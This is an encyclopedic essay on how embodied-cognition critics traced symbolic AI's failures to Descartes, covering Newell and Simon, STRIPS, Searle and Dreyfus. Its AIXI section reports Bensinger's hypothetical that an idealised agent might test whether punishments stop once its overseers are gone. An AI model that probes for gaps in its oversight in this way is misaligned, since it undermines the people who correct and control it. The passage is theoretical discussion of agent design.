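# Embodied Cognition and the Critique of Mind-Body Dualism in Symbolic AI

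## From Descartes's thinking thing to the thinking machine

Embodied cognition is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science that the body beyond the brain shapes a creature's thinking or is part of it. Its advocates have developed their position largely in opposition to symbolic AI, the approach that dominated artificial intelligence research from the mid-1950s to the 1980s. Symbolic AI programs solve problems by applying explicit rules to explicit symbols. Their builders held that any suitable machine could run them, regardless of its material or whether it had a body that could move. Critics replied that such programs could not cope with skill, relevance, meaning or events that unfold in real time. Many of them blamed the division between mind and body that René Descartes drew in the seventeenth century, which they said symbolic AI had inherited.

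### Descartes on mind and body

In *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes resolved to treat as false anything he could find the least reason to doubt, including the evidence of his senses. He found that he could pretend he had no body and that there was no world, but not that he did not exist, because pretending was itself something he did. He concluded that he was a substance "whose essence or nature is only thinking", which needed no location and depended on nothing material. In the vocabulary of the period, a substance is a thing that can exist in its own right.

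The argument is weak as it stands. A reader may be sure that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and doubt that Mary Ann Evans did, even though they are the same woman. Likewise, Descartes's ability to doubt his body while being sure of his mind might show only that he knew one thing under two descriptions.

Descartes offered a more careful version of his argument in the *Sixth Meditation* (1641). He argues that God could create anything Descartes clearly and distinctly understands, just as he understands it. So if he can clearly and distinctly understand one thing apart from another, God could make the one without the other, and things that can exist apart are two things. He has a clear idea of himself as a thinking thing that takes up no space, and a clear idea of body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. He concludes that he is distinct from his body and could exist without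 it. This view, that mind and body are two distinct kinds of thing, is called substance dualism. The argument depends on the claim that his idea of himself leaves out nothing essential. Someone might find it easy to conceive of thought without a brain because they know too little about thinking.

Descartes had a separate argument from divisibility. He could always divide a body further in thought, but he could find no parts in himself as a mind. He held that the same mind wills, understands and senses, and that losing a foot takes nothing away from it.

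Descartes also insisted that mind and body "form a unit", a half of his doctrine that later writers often leave out. If he were in his body only as a sailor is in a ship, he wrote, he would notice an injury by looking, the way the sailor notices a broken plank. Instead he feels pain. He described pain, hunger and thirst as confused ways of thinking that come from the mingling of the two substances. In his reply to the sixth set of objections to the *Meditations*, he explained that this close union does not give mind and body a common nature. Thought and extension belong together only as bones and flesh do, because both occur in the same animal, whereas shape and motion share a nature, as do understanding and willing.

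The division also let Descartes attribute much to the body. In the *Discourse* he described the body as a machine, far better made than the automata of his day but no different in principle. Its workings included the heartbeat, digestion, sleep, the imprinting of sense impressions on the brain, memory, and any movement of the limbs that the will does not direct. He thought animals were only machines of this kind, so a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey would be indistinguishable from a real monkey. This raised the question of whether a machine in the shape of a man could also be mistaken for a real one.

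Descartes argued that two tests would always expose a machine built to imitate a human. The University of Pittsburgh's *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* labels them the language test and the action test. On the language test, he granted that a machine might utter words that fit what someone did to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place or crying out in pain when touched in another. But he held that it could not arrange words in varied ways to respond to the meaning of whatever was said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. He did not think speech organs explained the difference, because magpies and parrots can pronounce words but do not converse, while people born deaf and mute invent signs of their own.

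The action test concerns conduct in general. Machines might match or beat people at several tasks, but they would fail at others, and the failures would show that they acted "not by knowledge, but only by the arrangement of their organs". Excelling at one task is therefore little evidence of a mind, since a clock keeps time better than any person and no one thinks it has one. Descartes argued that reason is "a universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, whereas an organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. He concluded that it was "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to contain enough arrangements for all the events of life. This was a judgment based on the machines he knew, and it did not prove that matter cannot think.

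### Reasoning as reckoning

Other philosophers of the time doubted that reason needed a special substance. In *Leviathan* (1651), published ten years after the *Meditations*, Hobbes wrote that reason "is nothing but Reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. He held that logicians add two names to make an affirmation, two affirmations to make a syllogism, and several syllogisms to make a demonstration, just as arithmeticians add numbers. He thought the same went on without words. A man who sees a distant shape has the idea of a body. When it comes nearer and moves, he adds the idea of something animated, and when it speaks, he adds the idea of something rational. The sum is the idea of a human being. As the stranger walks away, the man subtracts these ideas one at a time. Hobbes, a materialist, rejected Descartes's thinking substance and listed "immaterial substances" with round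 quadrangles among phrases that have no meaning.

Hobbes was vague about what exactly the adding consists in. The precise answer came from logic about two and a half centuries later. Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), traced the roots of their work in AI to Gottlob Frege and to Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, who tried to restate mathematics in a formal notation. In such a system a proof is a series of lines, and each line must follow from earlier ones by a rule that refers only to the shapes of the signs. From "P" and "if P then Q" one can write "Q", whatever P and Q mean. Newell and Simon called this the stage at which logic became a game with meaningless tokens. They regarded the loss of meaning as a gain for the time being, because a mechanism can carry out a procedure that depends only on shape.

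Alan Turing described such a mechanism in the 1930s. A Turing machine has a tape of unlimited length that holds signs, and a control unit with a finite number of states. At each step the control unit reads one sign and, depending on that sign and its current state, writes a sign, moves along the tape and enters another state. Emil Post and Alonzo Church reached equivalent results from different starting points, which persuaded many people that the three had captured what computation is. Turing also showed that one such machine can do the work of all the others if its tape carries a description of the machine to imitate. He wrote that there is no need for "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs", a line the AI researcher Nils Nilsson quotes in his lecture slides.

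In his action test, Descartes assumed that a machine needs a new arrangement of parts for each new action. A universal machine can perform different actions with the same parts by changing its program, which removes his reason for thinking such versatility impossible in a machine. It does not follow that some program would answer aptly whatever anyone said to it, or act sensibly in all the events of life. A universal machine can do only what some Turing machine can do, and whether human conduct falls within that range is a further question.

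According to Newell and Simon, the logicians' game and Turing's tape still lacked one ingredient, the use of signs to stand for things. They dated that idea to 1956, when they and their colleague Cliff Shaw developed list processing, a way of organising a computer's memory in which a list can hold the addresses of other lists. A pattern in one place then gives the machine access to a structure somewhere else. Colleagues kept asking them where the data were, and found it strange to hear that there were only symbols that led to other symbols.

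### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Newell and Simon, both of Carnegie-Mellon University, gave the lecture in October 1975 on receiving the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. Its central idea is the physical symbol system. They define *symbols* as physical patterns that can be parts of a larger structure, an *expression*, where they are physically related in some way, such as being side by side. The system also has *processes* that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. A physical symbol system is therefore a machine that produces a changing collection of expressions over time, and it exists in a world that contains more than those expressions.

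Two further notions, *designation* and *interpretation*, connect the structures with that world and with the machine's own activity. An expression designates an object when, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression when the expression designates a process and the system, given the expression, can carry out that process. Newell and Simon added conditions that make the system fully general. Any symbol may designate any expression, regardless of the symbol's shape. The system must be able to build and alter expressions without restriction, and to hold as many of them as it needs.

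Most of the later argument depends on two terms that fit this scheme. A *representation* is an inner state that stands for something else and that the system uses in its place, such as an expression that designates a block or a room. A *rule* is an instruction to carry out a certain process on expressions of a certain form whenever they are present. The system follows the rule by matching forms.

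Newell and Simon then stated the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient ..." "Necessary" means that any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised further to show general intelligence. They took general intelligent action to have the same scope as human action, so that in any real situation the system's behaviour suits its ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. This is close to the standard Descartes set in the action test, which he thought no machine could meet.

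Newell and Simon presented the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim that might be false, comparable to the germ theory of disease. The evidence for sufficiency was to come from building programs that perform tasks calling for intelligence, and the evidence for necessity from psychological research showing that human thought is itself the work of a symbol system. They also counted the lack of an equally specific rival as support. A single intelligent system that was not a symbol system would refute the necessity claim. Sufficiency is much harder to disprove, because a defender can always answer a failed program by proposing a larger or better organised one. Newell acknowledged in the abstract of *Physical symbol systems* (1980) that it is a further hypothesis that the symbols people use every day are symbols in the theory's sense. When Nilsson (2007) reviewed the criticisms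 in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, he was still addressing the objections that symbols need grounding and that intelligence needs non-symbolic processing.

Newell and Simon argued that a symbol system solves problems by search. Stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. The system solves the problem when it generates a candidate that passes the test. Because trying every candidate would take far too long, the system must use heuristics, rules of thumb that steer it towards likely ones.

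### Two blocks and a hand

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), a planner written for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute, represents the world as a list of statements in logical notation. Each action has an operator, a rule that lists the action's preconditions, the statements to delete afterwards and the statements to add.

In a simple example, a robot hand that can hold one block at a time must put block A on block B. At the start, both blocks are on the table with nothing on top of them and the hand is empty, which is usually written as ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B) and handempty. The goal is written as on(A, B). Two operators are enough to reach it, and the versions below follow Vanderbilt University's (2019) course notes. The planner replaces x and y with the names of blocks.

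| Operator | Preconditions | Facts to delete | Facts to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickup(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | holding(x), clear(y) | handempty, on(x, y), clear(x) |

Dyer's *Planning*, lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, presents the same content but combines the last two columns into a single list of effects, with a negation sign on every fact that ceases to hold.

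The planner works backwards from the goal, on(A, B). That fact is not on the list of current facts, so the planner looks for an operator that would add a fact of that form. It finds stack(x, y) and substitutes A for x and B for y. Applying stack(A, B) requires holding(A) and clear(B). Only clear(B) is on the list, so holding(A) becomes a new goal. The planner finds an operator that adds it, pickup(x), and substitutes A for x. The preconditions of pickup(A) are ontable(A), clear(A) and handempty, which are all on the list. The planner now works forwards, applying pickup(A) and then stack(A, B).

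| Stage | Facts on the list |
|---|---|
| Start | ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
| After pickup(A) | ontable(B), clear(B), holding(A) |
| After stack(A, B) | ontable(B), on(A, B), clear(A), handempty |

The first step deletes three facts and adds holding(A). The second deletes holding(A) and clear(B), then adds handempty, on(A, B) and clear(A). The list now contains the goal, so the planner stops with the plan "pick up A, stack A on B". The fact ontable(B) stays on the list because neither operator mentions it. This default is convenient because it avoids having to state everything an action leaves unchanged, a difficulty that became notorious in the field as the frame problem.

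In Newell and Simon's terms, "ontable(A)" is an expression made of the symbols "ontable" and "A", the operators are expressions that designate processes, and the planner interprets them. Fikes and Nilsson distinguished an operator, which changes the list, from its action routine, which makes the robot do something. All the problem solving takes place on the list, and the hand then carries out the result.

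The list can stand in for the table only under strong assumptions. *Planning 1*, a set of slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, states them. Each action happens in one indivisible step and has exactly the effects its operator lists. Nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The agent knows every relevant fact, and anything absent from the list is false. Even under these assumptions, a third block can cause trouble. Suppose C sits on A, with B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that first puts A on B must take A off again to get B onto C. If it starts by putting B on C, A ends up under both. The classic STRIPS program, which took goals one at a time, could not handle this case properly, though minor changes let it solve simple versions, and such difficulties looked like ordinary engineering problems.

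The approach had many strengths. It explained how a purely physical thing could reason without appealing to a soul, and it offered one theory for people and machines alike. Its claims were definite enough to be written as computer programs, and when a program failed, its makers could inspect it to see why. Newell and Simon could also compare their programs with what people said while thinking aloud as they solved problems, and they took many of the mechanisms of their General Problem Solver from such records. Early results were encouraging. Their first notable program, Logic Theorist, looked for proofs in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and the 1956 report on it, *The Logic Theory Machine*, describes its reliance on heuristics like those observed in human problem solvers. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence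 Program*, it proved 38 of the book's first 52 theorems and found a new and better proof for one of them, theorem 2.85. Chess programs went from merely legal play to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years. Newell and Simon acknowledged that these were among the easy and well-structured tasks, but in 1975 they saw no sign of a limit. When symbolic AI ran into trouble outside such tasks, its critics traced the trouble to Descartes.

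## In what sense symbolic AI is dualist

Critics called symbolic AI Cartesian for different reasons. Some objected that it treats the mind as a program and the brain as hardware that another machine could replace. Others objected that it cuts reasoning off from sensing and moving, or that it pictures the mind as a store of inner representations separate from the outer world. Symbolic AI is not dualist in Descartes' sense, because it does not claim that minds are immaterial.

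No leading AI researcher believed that the mind is a nonphysical substance. Newell and Simon called their symbol systems "physical" partly because these systems obey the laws of physics and can be built from engineered components. They also denied that there is any "intelligence principle", and compared the idea to the "vital principle" once thought to separate living things from dead matter. They thought intelligence had structural requirements instead, such as the ability to store and manipulate symbols.

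### The mind as a program

Functionalism is the philosophical position closest to symbolic AI. It holds that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is, whatever material plays that role. Hilary Putnam developed an influential version in the 1960s, partly by comparing minds with computing machines. Pain, for example, is usually caused by injury, and it causes wincing, a wish for it to stop and care with the injured part. For a functionalist, any state with that pattern of causes and effects is pain, whether it occurs in a human brain, in the very different nervous system of an octopus or in a circuit. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realizability. Programs are the clearest example, because the same program can run on machines that have no kind of part in common. The planner that put block A on block B would have found the same plan on vacuum tubes as on microchips.

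Functionalism therefore gave AI researchers a reason to study thinking without studying brains. The philosopher John Searle thought it also made them dualists. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. His main argument was the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who follows a program's rules for Chinese without understanding any. Near the end, he wrote that strong AI makes sense only on the assumption that "where the mind is concerned, the brain doesn't matter".

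Searle argued that strong AI aims to produce a mind by writing and running a program, and a program does not depend on what runs it. It could run on a computer made of toilet paper and small stones, or of water pipes, and as far as strong AI is concerned, a Cartesian soul could run it too. So if running the right program is enough for a mind, the mind has no essential connection with the brain. Searle called this view Cartesian because it leaves what is specifically mental without any intrinsic tie to the brain's actual properties, though he granted that it is not the traditional doctrine of two substances. He thought that AI writers who attacked dualism had not noticed that they presupposed a version of it. He also pointed out that many people expect a computer simulation of thinking to produce thought, though nobody expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk.

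A philosopher commenting on the article in the same journal agreed that functionalism is a kind of dualism, but wrote that the division is between form and content, and that only form counts in functionalism. His description is more accurate, because a program specifies operations on the shapes of symbols without reference to what the symbols are about.

Searle's own label, dualism, confuses independence from any particular material with independence from matter altogether. Chess can be played with pieces of wood or ivory, or with marks on paper, but it needs some physical record of the position. Nobody concludes from this that chess is immaterial. Even if souls existed and could play chess, that would tell us nothing about the games people play on boards. Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine and described computer science as the study of "the programmed, living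 machine". On their account, a program has no intelligence when it is not running.

The part of the accusation that remains is that symbolic AI treats nothing peculiar to the brain's chemistry as essential to having a mind. Strong AI is wrong if thinking is like lactation, where the chemistry is essential, but the objection fails if thinking is like arithmetic, where a machine that simulates adding two numbers has added them. The two sides disagree about which comparison is right, and calling one side dualist does not settle it.

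Searle's position has a similar difficulty. He allowed that a machine could think if it had causal powers equal to the brain's. Another commentator asked how anyone would recognise such a machine in silicon except by an abstract description of what it has in common with a brain. If relying on such a description is dualism, Searle is a dualist too. He could answer that the machine and the brain share a causal power, not a program, just as two unrelated drugs may both lower a fever. But then he objects specifically to formal descriptions, and his objection depends on the Chinese room showing that no formal description could be enough.

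### Reasoning apart from sensing and moving

Michael Anderson's 2003 survey *Embodied Cognition: A Field Guide* treats the separation of reason from perception and action as central to the Cartesian attitude. Descartes held that animals are mere machines, yet can sense, remember and move their limbs. If so, thinking must be a further ability that humans have. Someone who accepts this can study thought without studying perception or action.

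Symbolic AI is largely dualist in the sense that it treats thinking separately from the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes traditional cognitive science as treating central cognition in abstraction from the bodily mechanisms of sensing and motor control, and cites AI research programmes as examples. STRIPS fits this description because it does all its problem solving on a list of facts. Given the same facts, its search would be the same whether the robot's hand had two fingers or five, or if there were no robot and a student typed in the facts.

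Researchers can separate reasoning from perception for convenience without believing that the two are separate in nature, just as physiologists study the heart in isolation without believing that it works independently of the body. This separation becomes a theory of mind only if researchers also assume that the missing parts can be added later without changing the account of reasoning. Embodied critics reject this assumption because they think an account that starts from complete lists of facts has already left out the difficult part, which is how a creature comes to have the right facts in the right form for what it is doing.

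Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, suggests the name "intellectualism" for what these critics oppose, meaning the view that gives abstract thought too large a role in explaining how people get about in the world. He reports two complaints, both of which can apply to a materialist. One is that intellectualism ignores most of cognition, since making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen is more typical of human problem solving than proving that there are infinitely many primes. The other is that it gets the order of explanation backwards, because abstract thought grows out of bodily skill.

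Wolfendale defends abstraction, and his best example is from geometry. A theorem by the mathematician Stephen Smale implies that one can turn a sphere inside out without creasing it, provided the surface may pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and when Smale proved the theorem nobody could picture how to do it. Several mathematicians eventually found a way by working together, and one of them, Bernard Morin, was blind. People with different senses had evidently been thinking about the same object. Wolfendale concludes that the bodily abilities that make thought possible need not limit what it can reach. The example supports that conclusion, but it gives less support to the idea that reasoning could begin without a body, since Morin lacked sight but had hands and a lifetime of moving through space.

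### Inner representations and an outer world

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, traced symbolic AI to several philosophers besides Descartes. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalled that students from the university's AI laboratory who took his course told him they were succeeding where philosophers had failed for two thousand years. When he evaluated Newell and Simon's work in 1963, he was surprised to find that they had learned a great deal from philosophers. He named Hobbes's claim that reasoning is calculating, Descartes's mental representations, Leibniz's "universal characteristic" (a set of basic terms in which one could express all knowledge), Kant's idea that concepts are rules, Frege's formalization of such rules, and the logical atoms postulated in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. Dreyfus concluded that AI researchers were "turning rationalist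 philosophy into a research program" without realizing it.

Hobbes is on this list, and he was a materialist, so the legacy he shares with Descartes cannot be a belief in two substances. Dreyfus says that AI researchers combined representationalism, conceptualism, formalism and logical atomism, and he does not mention dualism. Descartes contributed the idea that the mind deals with the world through inner representations of it. Following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus connects this idea with a picture of the world as a collection of meaningless facts to which the mind assigns values. In their view, it does not help to store the further fact that a hammer is for hammering, because that fact leaves out the hammer's relation to nails, to the purpose of building something and to the user's skill.

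In *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler (2005) extracts from Descartes a set of explanatory principles that he calls Cartesian psychology, and argues that they survive among the deep assumptions of orthodox cognitive science. Wong (2006), in a review of the book, counts eight principles and reports that, on Wheeler's account, orthodox cognitive science kept them after it had given up dualism. Under these principles, the subject is separate from the objects around it, the mind is a general-purpose reasoning machine that takes inputs from perception and bodily states and computes a suitable result, and intelligence can be explained largely without reference to the body or the surroundings.

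The blocks planner matches this description closely, and Wheeler helpfully makes clear that "Cartesian" does not mean "dualist" here. But he applies the same diagnosis to connectionist models, which are networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. This makes it less useful for explaining what went wrong with symbolic AI in particular. If both approaches share the Cartesian principles, those principles cannot explain why networks came to do well at tasks, such as recognising images, on which hand-written rules had done badly.

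Wheeler also accepts that Cartesian thinking sometimes happens. The reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives his own work as an example. When he plans his next paragraph with Wheeler's book closed, he is thinking about absent things in a more or less rule-governed way, and on Wheeler's view he is probably using full symbolic representations, much as a Cartesian subject would. Wheeler claims that such episodes are a special case and that cognitive science should begin with everyday activity. Wong objects that Wheeler gives no positive argument for this priority beyond citing Heidegger. The objection has some force, because even if most of life consists of everyday activity, it does not follow that explanations of planning or proof must start there.

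### An agent outside its own world

The most literal form of dualism in AI theory is in the mathematical definition of AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No one could build AIXI, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its actions. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

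Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems, compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and never has to think about himself. Real agents, they say, are more like Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it and is made of the same kind of parts. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic". AIXI's hypotheses are all computable but AIXI itself is not, so in their words it is "made out of a different sort of stuff" from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also call the original version of AIXI, which Hutter invented, "a Cartesian dualist".

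The formula assumes that AIXI will choose its future actions in the same way whatever happens in the meantime, and none of AIXI's hypotheses describes damage to its hardware that would make it choose differently. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that such an agent cannot represent its own behaviour as depending on a physical object that the world can damage. This is known as the anvil problem, because an AIXI-like robot might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. Bensinger argues that punishing the robot whenever it went near danger might not solve this, because it might test whether the punishments stop once the people who deliver them are gone. A commenter on his article who had discussed the matter with Hutter reported that Hutter did not expect trouble in practice, since the robot would see its own body through its camera and model most of its hardware.

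Theorists have since tried to include the agent in the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter favour a version that can treat its own actions as products of the same kind of process as everything else, though it still needs unlimited computing power. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) define agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, so each hypothesis describes a universe that contains the agent. Symbolic AI never needed this change, since the blocks planner's list already contains a fact about the robot's own body, handempty. If a programmer added to every operator the precondition that the computer is working, the planner would reject any plan that smashed the computer halfway through.

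### The argument from inheritance

Taken together, the complaints about reasoning and representation supply the materials for a historical argument against symbolic AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. Descartes separated the reasoning mind from the body that senses and moves, and held that the mind knows the world through inner representations.
2. Symbolic AI has the same structure. A program reasons over representations, with sensors and motors at its edges.
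3. It has that structure because its builders took it over from philosophy, often without noticing.
4. The structure misdescribes intelligent creatures, whose understanding depends on bodily skill and on involvement in a situation.
5. So symbolic AI will fail wherever intelligence depends on skill and involvement, and its failures count against Descartes's picture.

Newell and Simon could dispute the likeness. On their definition, an expression designates an object only if it gives the system access to that object, so a machine sealed off from the world would have no symbols for anything outside itself. Descartes's thinking thing, by contrast, could have all its ideas with no body and no world. The difference is real, but it helps their defence less than it might seem, because the access can be very thin. The typed line ontable(A) provides some access as long as a robot arm eventually acts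 on it, and the definition doesn't specify what sort of body should provide the rest.

Descartes also introduced an immaterial mind because he thought no arrangement of parts could reason, whereas symbolic AI tries to find one that can. Hobbes is a more natural ancestor. A defender of the historical argument can reply that symbolic AI assigns the work of the Cartesian mind to a machine, which still receives ideas, reasons about them internally and directs a body. This reply, which is essentially Wheeler's position, is persuasive, but it means the argument no longer relies on the doctrine that mind and body are separate substances.

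The historical premise has good support, since Newell and Simon themselves traced their hypothesis to Frege, Whitehead and Russell. But an idea's ancestry does not show that it is false. The critique therefore depends on whether the Cartesian structure misdescribes intelligent creatures, which both sides treated as a question of evidence. Newell and Simon offered their hypothesis as an empirical one, and Dreyfus says that, with Heidegger as his guide, he began to look for signs that the research programme was degenerating.

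### Splits that embodied theories keep

Some alternatives to symbolic AI have divisions of their own. *Embodied AI as Science* points out that much work on robots is compatible with "robotic functionalism", in which the body connects representations to the world while thought itself remains "syntactically driven internal manipulation of representations". The body of such a robot gives its symbols their meaning, but reasoning is as separate from sensing and moving as it was in the blocks planner. Wheeler moves further from symbolic AI but keeps some inner representations, "action-oriented" ones that carry only what matters to the agent's current activity. Dreyfus, who thought skilled activity does not need an inner model of the world, called this "pseudo Heideggerian AI".

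Searle held that thinking depends on the brain's causal powers, but his argument gives the arms and the gut no role except as things connected to a brain. An embodied theorist may reasonably object that he no longer separates the mind from the brain but still separates the brain from the rest of the body.

The tradition of Maurice Merleau-Ponty, which has done most to put the body at the centre of accounts of the mind, distinguishes the "lived body", through which a person acts and perceives, from the biological body that a doctor examines. Wolfendale notes that the two do not coincide. Nobody has a lived experience of their lymph nodes, while a skilled pool player feels the ball at the tip of the cue, and a well-fitted prosthetic hand can become part of the lived body without being alive. He takes this to suggest that an artificial body could play the same role in cognition as a natural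 one. He distinguishes three things that cognition may need from a body: physical realization, causal interaction with an environment, or an immediate practical grip on that environment, of the kind people show when they reach for a cup without planning the movement. A blocks planner connected to a robot arm has a physical realization and a little interaction, but it has no such practical grip because it works only from a list and two rules.

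## Whether skill can be written down as rules

Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they keep it upright. If they are following rules without noticing, a programmer who worked out those rules could give a machine the same skill, and the blocks planner would only need more rules. Hubert Dreyfus argued for more than forty years that skill does not consist of rules, so adding more rules would never produce it.

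### Knowing how and knowing that

In the 1940s, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the terms of this dispute, "knowing that" and "knowing how". Someone who knows that bishops move diagonally can state a fact, but knowing how to play chess well or tell a joke is an ability, and a person may have it without being able to state any facts about it. Ryle thought that many philosophers had tried to reduce know-how to knowledge of facts. On their view, a person acts skilfully by first consulting the right rules and then following them.

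In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle objected that if every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, the result would be an infinite regress. People can consult rules well or badly. A chess player, for example, may recall an irrelevant maxim or misapply a good one. On this view, the player would need a second rule for choosing and applying the maxim, a third for applying the second, and so on, and would never move a piece. Because people do play chess, they must exercise some of their skill without consulting rules.

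Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagined a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. After 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists he is continuing in the same way. The teacher can explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not a further interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do after training.

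A computer running a symbolic AI program avoids this regress because its processor carries out basic instructions without needing further rules. Each instruction reaches the processor as a pattern of voltages. The pattern for "add" opens some electronic gates and closes others, and the circuit produces the sum, just as a lock opens for the right key without following instructions. Engineers have built in the kind of competence that Ryle said must exist, and a great many stored rules might still produce skill when combined with it.

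A harder version of the problem is deciding whether a rule fits the situation. The blocks planner applies pickup(A) correctly if its list contains clear(A), but its wiring cannot ensure that "clear" is a sensible description of a block with coffee spilled on it. A rule for judging descriptions would itself need a description of the situation to work on. Dreyfus based his case on this difficulty.

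### Three abilities and four kinds of task

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a talk he gave in 1964 at the RAND Corporation, which later published it, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers with alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and spent centuries trying to get gold from lead. He saw early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He attributed the stagnation to three human abilities that he thought digital programs lacked.

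Dreyfus used the term "fringe consciousness" for awareness of things outside the focus of attention. Newell and Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, who noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended and then worked through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers far fewer than a hundred positions per move, so Dreyfus doubted that the player had found the rook by checking the pieces one at a time. He also rejected the idea that the player had been counting unconsciously, because a player who could do that quickly and accurately would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting partway through.

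People solving a problem can tell what is essential from what is accidental. To let their logic program plan with simplified expressions, Newell, Shaw and Simon sorted its twelve operators into eight essential ones, such as the one that turns "P or P" into "P", and four inessential ones, such as the one that turns "P or Q" into "Q or P". Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers did this sorting before the program ran. A program that had to do its own sorting would need a higher program to structure that problem, and the higher program would need another above it.

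Dreyfus called the remaining ability "ambiguity tolerance" and took his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. In the example, Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the text then says, "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this pen is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out. Dreyfus added that people remove only as much ambiguity as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means something different to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and the speaker doesn't have a particular distance in mind in either case.

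He then sorted tasks into four classes, according to how far they call on these abilities.

| Class of task | Examples | What Dreyfus expected from digital programs |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context are irrelevant | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Simple formal: explicit rules and a manageable number of possibilities | Noughts and crosses, checkers, proofs by a fixed procedure | Success |
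| Complex formal: explicit rules but too many possibilities to work through | Chess, go | A little progress |
| Non-formal: meaning depends on a context nobody has spelled out | Riddles, ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | None |

Hubert Dreyfus wrote that "machines are perfect Cartesians" because they can handle only the separate, definite items that Descartes called clear and distinct ideas. He expected that significant progress on chess and everyday language would require a different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example. His argument did not yet rely on the body. He suggested in a footnote that the body might be crucial to intelligence, but declined to defend the idea there.

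### Four assumptions and the skilled body

Before discussing the body in his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus identified four assumptions that he thought sustained AI researchers' optimism. The *biological* assumption is that the brain works with something like on-off switches. He answered that although a neuron's pulses are all-or-nothing, their rate and timing vary continuously and seem to carry information. The *psychological* assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information. He accused psychologists of confusing information in the everyday sense, which has meaning, with the engineer Claude Shannon's technical sense, which ignores meaning.

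The *epistemological* assumption matters most, because an AI researcher can give up the other two and keep it. This is the assumption that rules can describe all orderly behaviour, and that a computer could use them to reproduce that behaviour even if people do not follow them. Dreyfus gave the example of a rule that cyclists should steer along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. No cyclist uses this rule, though it describes what cyclists achieve. He doubted that a description which leaves out the particular situation could guide a machine from moment to moment. He accepted that a computer could in principle simulate the brain's physics, but thought the calculation would be hopelessly large. He also said that such a machine would be solving equations about chemistry rather than processing the information that a person processes.

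Finally, the *ontological* assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, which a program can store one by one. Dreyfus's objection came from Heidegger, and he also applied it to the question of how a program could find the relevant facts among those it had stored. He and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, returned to Heidegger's hammer in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), and stressed that its user need not represent the skill in the mind at all. A carpenter at work attends to the shelf and hardly notices the hammer. If the hammer is too heavy, the carpenter stops and considers its weight. Heidegger concluded that people notice objects as things with properties mainly when smooth use breaks down. If he was right, a program should not start from lists of properties.

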